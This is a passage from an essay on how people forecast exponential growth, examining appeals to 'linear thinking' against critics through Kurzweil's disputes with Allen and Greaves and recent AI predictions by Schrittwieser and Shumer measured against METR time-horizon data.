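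Caution can also lower forecasts when progress comes in jumps. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance each year that a breakthrough multiplies a score. A small improvement is then the most likely result for next year, and a forecaster who gives a median will predict one. If the breakthrough comes, the forecast will look far too low. A forecaster who gives a range should still allow for the breakthrough, but the Hypermind forecasters thought a score of 50 per cent on MATH had hardly any chance. This may be partly because the platform limited how wide some of their ranges could be.

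Doubts about a measure can also affect forecasts. Some people in the 2025 survey gave low forecasts for Cybench because they wrongly expected AI companies to withhold high scores to avoid drawing attention to the danger of cyberattacks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's most famous chart requires success only half the time and covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes its unrealistic tasks and its small, biased sample of human workers. These objections justify doubting that a long time horizon brings machines that can replace people, which is a question about premise 4, but they don't justify a low forecast for the time horizon itself.

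METR's November assessment partly supports such doubts. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecaster who expected models' programming to improve faster than their judgement would have been right. Such forecasters could predict both rapid growth on METR's older tasks and a late date for AI that can do most jobs without contradicting themselves.

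Other forecasters expect limits, such as a shortage of money, data or electricity. This would explain why the experts' date for an eight-hour horizon was later than a straight line implied. Expecting limits resembles trend damping, which has made recent AI forecasts less accurate.

Even people who work with exponential charts every day can forecast too little growth. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent that year. Economists whom Naam cites attribute much of the faster pace to higher spending, so it's unclear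 how much AI contributed. Both METR and Greenblatt understood exponential growth, but they had assumed that the growth rate would stay about the same.

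## When the appeal to linear intuition cannot be tested

A forecaster who tells a critic "you are thinking linearly" is explaining where the critic's doubt came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which discounts a belief by explaining what caused people to hold it. Even if the explanation is correct, the belief may still be true. For example, someone who cannot work out compound interest may still be right that a particular bank is about to fail.

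The British writer C. S. Lewis made fun of such arguments in an essay from the 1940s. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he need never refute anybody, only explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism". He thought one must show that a person is wrong before explaining why. If Lewis believes he has a lot of money in the bank and a friend suspects wishful thinking, the friend can find out whether Lewis is right only by adding up the account. If Lewis is wrong, his psychology may explain the mistake.

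For a technology forecast, the equivalent of calculating an account balance is checking that the quantity will keep growing exponentially and that its growth will bring the predicted outcome (premises 3 and 4 of the argument against the sceptics).

### What the appeal can fairly do

The appeal to linear intuition has a fair use. If a bias is common, a hunch that the bias could have produced deserves less trust. Suppose Dora thinks a technology is equally likely to grow fast or slowly. A stranger then tells her that fast growth is absurd but gives no reasons. How much this should change her view depends on how often such a person would say this if fast growth were coming. The percentages below are invented.

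| Who is doubting | Doubts if growth will be fast | Doubts if growth will be slow | Dora's new estimate for fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good judge of growth | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Someone who finds nearly all fast growth absurd | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| A stranger with a one-in-three chance of being the second kind | 43% | 85% | 34% |

Roughly one in three Americans ignored compounding in Levy and Tasoff's test. At that rate, learning about the bias would raise Dora's estimate from 20 to 34 per cent. Even if she knew the stranger was biased, her estimate would only return to about 50 per cent, where she started. Evidence of bias can justify disregarding someone's doubt, but the doubt would support the forecast only if people doubted fast growth more often when it was coming than when it wasn't.

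The discount also applies only to hunches. If the stranger says the chips will overheat, Dora can ask an engineer, and it no longer matters how the stranger came to think of it.

Sceptics use debunking arguments too. *I, Robot*, a 2009 profile of Kurzweil, quotes an anonymous colleague who calls his work a very public midlife crisis, and some of his associates thought fear of death drove his ideas. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* makes a similar charge against prophets in general, that they like to place the great event within their own lifetimes. That claim, at least, can be tested. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no sign that the dates clustered towards the end of the predictors' lives. Such a pattern might have been a reason to trust Kurzweil's date less, but it would not have affected the quality of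 his data on computing.

### Theories that explain their own critics

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers might have measured a different amount during the eclipse of 1919. The followers of Marx and Freud whom he had known in Vienna took no such risk. They could explain whatever happened, and they said their critics refused to see the truth because of class interests or repressions.

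An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, and much of what Kurzweil has published is falsifiable. His forecast of computing power for 2019, for instance, turned out far too high. The problem arises when a forecaster answers objections or bad results with a defense that would work against any objection or result.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman studied such responses in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011). They define an immunizing strategy as an argument that believers bring in from outside to protect a set of beliefs from criticism. An epistemic defence mechanism also protects the beliefs, but it is part of the belief system itself. A psychoanalyst who interprets a patient's rejection of a diagnosis as "resistance" is using such a mechanism, because psychoanalytic theory already predicts that patients resist.

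Kurzweil's claim about intuition can be used to deflect criticism of exponential forecasts. If people think linearly, most of them will reject such forecasts, so each rejection can be mistaken for confirmation. Most people would also reject an exponential forecast that was false, so their rejection is weak evidence either way.

A forecaster who treats every objection as a symptom of bias leaves no way to be refuted. Kurzweil can explain ordinary people's doubts by linear intuition and experts' doubts by "scientist's pessimism", which together cover nearly everyone who might object. Answering only weak opponents also helps a forecaster avoid refutation. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) who heard Kurzweil speak at a conference on the singularity complained that he answered common misconceptions and didn't engage his smartest critics.

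A forecaster can also shield the claim from refutation by switching to another metric when one trend slows. Technologies have many measurable features, and some will be growing fast at any given time. If a forecaster can choose among ten independent measures after the fact, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of continuing to grow exponentially for a decade, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent.

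A forecaster can also call each slowdown a pause between technologies. This has sometimes been true, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But a forecaster who never says how long a pause may last can't be proved wrong. Kurzweil's computing forecast for 2019 was about nine doublings too high, or seven and a half years of growth at his predicted rate. If that shortfall counts as a pause, it's hard to know what evidence would show that the exponential growth had ended.

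The simplest protection is to give no date. A forecast that something will happen "soon" never comes due.

### Five tests

Any of these replies may be correct on a particular occasion, and they become fair if the forecaster sets the terms before the results come in. Five tests show whether that has happened:

1. The forecaster names a quantity that other people can measure.
2. The forecast includes a doubling time, a date and a margin of error.
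3. The forecaster says which result would count as a failure.
4. There is evidence that the critic really did extrapolate in a straight line.
5. A separate argument links the quantity to the predicted outcome.

A forecast can pass all five and still be wrong. Failing some of them makes it harder for anyone to find out.

If a forecast's margin of error is too wide, its success can't distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every two years, so that it grows 32-fold in ten. If she allows for a doubling time between one and a half and three years, her range runs from about 10-fold to about 100-fold. Linear growth at the expected initial rate would give about 4.5-fold, which is outside her range, so a success would count in favour of exponential growth. If she allows for a doubling time of up to five years, her range starts at 4-fold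 and includes the linear result, so her forecast could succeed even if growth were linear.

Evidence for the fourth test could be a published calculation that adds the same amount each year, or a predicted date that equals the remaining work divided by today's pace, but a late date alone isn't enough. The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios come close to such evidence because their annual additions are nearly constant.

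### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a critique of Kurzweil called "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They argued that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought this was unlikely to happen by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

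They called their main reason the "complexity brake". In passages that the website *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argue that scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system in greater depth. They describe progress in understanding the brain as irregular, with unpredictable insights between long stretches of slow laboratory work.

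A linear thinker expects the same amount of progress every year, but these two did not expect it to be so regular. They also wrote that Kurzweil's timetable requires a "massive acceleration" in brain science, and gave reasons for thinking it won't happen. They were disputing premises 3 and 4, that understanding of the brain grows exponentially and that faster hardware can substitute for that understanding.

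Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He said he had written it to answer the criticisms of his earlier work, mainly that Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) would end, that software wasn't keeping up with hardware, that the brain was too complicated, and that it had abilities no program could reproduce. None of these is a straight-line forecast, yet in the 2005 book Kurzweil calls the linear view the most important failure of people who predict the future.

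Much of Kurzweil's reply to Allen deals with the substance. Kurzweil argues that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposes, because the genome that specifies it contains only tens of millions of bytes of information once compressed. The biologist PZ Myers had already disputed this in 2010, arguing that the genome isn't a blueprint for the brain. But Kurzweil's argument is about the brain, so it is relevant whatever caused Allen's doubts.

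Other parts of the reply are harder to test. Allen and Greaves had remarked that "laws" like Kurzweil's work until they don't. Kurzweil answered with his usual claim that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, but he didn't say how long the long-run trend could stall before he would give up on it. He also attributed Allen's critique to scientist's pessimism, which was supposed to describe researchers absorbed in the details of their current experiments. That description fits Allen rather badly, since he was a software entrepreneur who funded brain research.

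Kurzweil's other named critics don't look like linear thinkers either. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had objected that an exponential curve has no special point, so a singularity will always seem near. That objection requires understanding exponential growth quite well. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected that Kurzweil gave no reason for any particular date apart from "exponential growth", and asked why it shouldn't be five years or fifty. He wrote that he didn't dispute the timescale itself.

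Kurzweil did at least give dates. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his answer to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) expected scientists to reverse-engineer the regions of the brain within about twenty years. In 2010, according to Myers, he allowed two decades for understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. These are slightly different goals, so he hadn't necessarily moved the deadline. The earlier deadline falls around 2026, and neuroscientists are far from meeting it. They finished the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain only in 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

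Meanwhile, engineers have built AI systems with a wide range of abilities by training very large networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of how people think. This is evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. It gives Kurzweil only limited support, because he too expected much of the progress to come from studying the brain.

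On the five tests, Kurzweil does well on the named quantity and the date, and he argues separately for a link between hardware and intelligence. He doesn't say what would show that the long-run trend had failed, and he has no evidence that Allen and Greaves extrapolated linearly. Allen and Greaves make an important testable claim themselves, since human-level AI before 2045 would prove them wrong. Their complexity brake is vaguer because they proposed no measure of scientific understanding, so nobody can tell how much complexity is slowing progress.

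### The critics of the Human Genome Project

Kurzweil also retold the story of the Human Genome Project in his reply to Allen. In this version, scientists had collected only 1 per cent of the genome halfway through the fifteen-year project. The amount then doubled roughly every year, and the project was finished seven years later. The arithmetic is right, because going from 1 to 100 per cent takes about 6.6 doublings.

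But the critics, who already differed between the 2001 and 2005 versions, change again in the 2011 version, where they believe in basic limits on how fast anyone can read DNA without destroying it. These critics were wrong about chemistry, but believing in a physical limit is neither linear thinking nor a failure to understand doubling.

Kurzweil names none of them in any of the three versions. The best-known critics of the time questioned whether the sequence was worth having rather than how long it would take. In 1990 the microbiologist Bernard Davis and his Harvard colleagues wrote to the journal *Science* that the project would take money from other research, and that sequencing the whole genome was a poor use of it. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg expected only a small part of the sequence to contain useful information.

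The Human Genome Project's slow start was also part of the plan. In 1988, the American National Research Council committee that recommended the project advised scientists to first map the genome and improve sequencing methods, and to leave most of the sequencing for later. Anyone who projected the first years' output in a straight line would have had to ignore this plan. Some biochemist may well have made such a projection to Kurzweil in person, but nobody else can check it.

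The closest to a named example of a linear forecaster is James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil describes a 2003 conference where speakers predicted the next fifty years. He says that nearly all of them used the previous fifty as their model. Watson predicted drugs that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years.

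Watson's fifty years run until 2053, but Kurzweil's ten ended in 2013 without such a drug. *Is it time to rethink the promise of genomics?* (Kurzweil, 2011) still described the mouse experiment as promising work that researchers hoped to repeat in humans. Powerful weight-loss drugs reached the market around 2021, but they work mainly by reducing hunger. Watson may have been thinking linearly, but he gave no calculation that would show whether he was. Kurzweil, who attributed Watson's forecast to linear thinking, made the worse forecast, at least for the first twenty years.

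The genome shows why the fifth test matters. The amount of DNA that scientists could read did grow exponentially, and this is the strongest part of Kurzweil's story. Yet in the same essay he writes that finishing the sequence was "just the beginning of another even more daunting process", understanding it. He compares a gene to a line of code, which a person can read perfectly without knowing what the program does. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* is more critical, citing reports that ten years of genome research had produced few medicines and might even have slowed drug companies by flooding them with information.

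Allen and Greaves had made much the same point about the brain, that collecting data quickly doesn't make a complicated system easy to understand. Kurzweil accepted this about the genome and cited the genome project against them in the same year.

### Schrittwieser's dated predictions

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared people who thought AI progress was ending with the politicians and commentators who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020, when a simple extrapolation would have shown what was coming.

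He based his case on two measurements. One was METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every seven months. The other was GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark made of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI system's work on these tasks with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. From these he made three predictions:

- By the middle of 2026, models would be able to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day.
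- By the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts in many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models would often outperform experts on many tasks.

The date set for the eight-hour prediction has arrived. The table projects METR's published horizon for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, to the end of June 2026.

| | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the pace of a seven-month doubling time | 4.7 hours |
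| Exponential growth, doubling every seven months | 6.6 hours |
| Schrittwieser's prediction | 8 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Schrittwieser called his extrapolation conservative, though the time horizon had to double about every six months to reach eight hours on schedule. It actually grew even faster. A linear extrapolation from GPT-5's horizon would have been far too low within a year. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gap is too wide for that change to explain.

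Schrittwieser didn't say how often a model had to succeed, which left a loophole in his prediction, though it may not have been deliberate. The chart he relied on uses a success rate of 50 per cent, and by that standard he was right. At 80 per cent, the longest horizon METR had published was 3 hours 6 minutes, so he would have been wrong by a factor of about two and a half. Most people who read that a model can work for a full day wouldn't expect it to fail at half of all day-long tasks.

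Schrittwieser's prediction about experts was much safer. When he wrote, Claude Opus 4.1 already matched or beat the human expert in nearly 48 per cent of GDPval comparisons, about two percentage points short of parity. OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a year before the deadline. But a linear thinker would also have expected the last two points, and so would somebody who believed that progress had almost stopped. The prediction was therefore not the kind Popper valued, which would be surprising if the theory were false.

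Schrittwieser named a quantity and a date, so he passes those two tests, though he gave no margins of error. He partly links the quantity to an outcome. GDPval covers real kinds of office work, but he gave no figure by which to judge his prediction that 2026 would be pivotal for the use of AI across the economy.

His weakest evidence is about his critics, whom he describes only in general terms. Some of them see that AI makes mistakes and conclude that it will never do a task as well as people. Others notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has levelled off. Both groups may be reasoning badly, but they expect almost no improvement, whereas someone who thinks linearly would expect steady improvement. In his essay's title he attributes their views to a failure to understand exponentials, but by his own description they are drawing large conclusions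 from a few conversations with a chatbot.

### Shumer's comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X in February 2026. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports X's own count of 73 million views within two days, but notes that these counts aren't always reliable. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune magazine, Shumer (2026) recalls that anyone who stockpiled toilet paper in February 2020 seemed odd, and that the whole world changed about three weeks later. He thinks AI is now at the same stage of something much bigger.

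Shumer only implies that his readers think linearly, through his comparison with the early pandemic, the standard example of growth that people failed to see coming. But he chose an outbreak that everyone knows became a pandemic. SARS, which also caused alarm in 2003, ended after about 8,000 cases. In September 2014 the American health authorities estimated that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. Governments and aid workers stepped in, and the entire epidemic came to fewer than 30,000 reported cases. People who thought the warnings were overblown were right both times. Judging how much weight an early doubt deserves requires counting these outbreaks as well.

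Shumer also declares the debate about whether AI is hitting a wall to be over. Anyone who still thinks it is, he writes, hasn't used the current models, "has an incentive to downplay what's happening", or is relying on experience from 2024. This leaves out anyone who has used the latest models, has nothing to gain, and disagrees for a reason. He mentions a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, but doesn't say what they are.

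One of Shumer's explanations is quite reasonable. He says the free versions of AI products were more than a year behind the paid ones, so many people were judging old technology. This is easy to test by having doubters try a current model and seeing whether they change their minds. The explanation also has nothing to do with how people picture growth.

The shortened essay includes no measured quantity, but the longer original does. A summary of Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, mentions METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and said it offered no data on whether the systems were reliable. According to *Something big is being sold*, he also pointed out that Shumer did not mention the 50 per cent success rate or that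 METR's tasks are mostly about coding.

Most of Shumer's dates are loose. He writes that the ability to disrupt work on a massive scale "could" arrive by the end of 2026, and that the next two to five years will be disorienting. He does cite one forecast that somebody could check by 2030. According to Shumer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. But when Amodei made the prediction in a 2025 interview, he said only that AI could do this.

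Shumer wrote in February 2026 that if AI "even kind of works" at a task today, one can be almost certain that it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months, which meant by August. METR's data allow a rough check if "kind of works" means succeeding half the time. In February the best model succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about 12 hours, or at least 5 hours at the bottom of METR's range. The newest model in METR's table at the start of September reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 3 hours. If one extends METR's curve further than the data justify, that model would reach 98 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. By this measure Shumer was clearly wrong, at least about software, even though METR's horizon had grown faster than almost anyone expected.

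Shumer's critics did not answer him with linear forecasts. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed. They object to his frightening comparison with a pandemic because they think fear will lead to bad laws and stop people from using the technology. Their objection may be a good reason to write a different essay, but it doesn't show that Shumer's forecast is wrong.

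In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón rejects the comparison between AI and a virus. He argues that a virus spreads regardless of institutional paperwork, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and legal liability. This is a valid objection to premise 4, because AI could improve as fast as Shumer says and still change most jobs slowly. But Pavón overstates the difference a little, since institutions did slow the virus, and a person can start using a chatbot without a purchasing department's approval.

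The critics also did some debunking. Pavón is certain Shumer wrote the essay with AI, and Marcus says it tells people what they want to hear. Shumer also sells AI products. This might make a reader trust his anecdotes less, but whether the models can do a lawyer's work doesn't depend on who wrote the essay or why.

### Sceptics who can't be wrong

Sceptics also have an untestable reply, which is that every exponential is really an S-curve. No measurement in any particular year could count against it, because a sceptic can say of continued growth that the curve hasn't bent yet and can take any slowdown as confirmation. The reply is probably true of almost everything that grows, so it doesn't help predict whether a given technology will stall next year or in fifty years.

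In a discussion of *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* on the website LessWrong, one commenter argues that the S-curve is the better model because the way it fails shows the modeller what they misjudged about how growth ends. An exponential forecast just fails at some unspecified point. His argument applies only if the sceptic specifies a ceiling, because an S-curve without one makes no prediction that differs from exponential growth.

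Other objections have the same weakness when they are general. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* says that Kurzweil chooses convenient examples and that plenty of technologies have broken his law of accelerating returns. A commenter replied that this common criticism is much less useful without specifics. If the reviewer had named processor clock speeds, which had stopped doubling by the time Kurzweil's book came out, Kurzweil would have had to answer with facts about chips.

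Some sceptics also dismiss their opponents by questioning their motives. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examined the forecasts of Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, much as he had graded Kurzweil's. He reports that sceptics often respond to such work by calling everyone who takes AI seriously a self-interested liar. Luu replies that he has no particular financial stake in AI companies. His finances shouldn't matter, because readers can compare Zitron's predictions with what happened.

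A sceptic can make the S-curve testable by putting numbers on it. Suppose she predicts that METR's 50 per cent time horizon will level off at one working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, a logistic curve with that ceiling would reach about 88 hours after fifteen months, while exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.3 months would reach the full 167. METR's margins of error are so wide that a single measurement might not settle which forecast was better. After another fifteen months, the logistic curve would reach about 154 hours and the exponential about 2,000. A measurement then would show one of the forecasts to be wrong, provided that METR had found tasks long enough to tell them apart.
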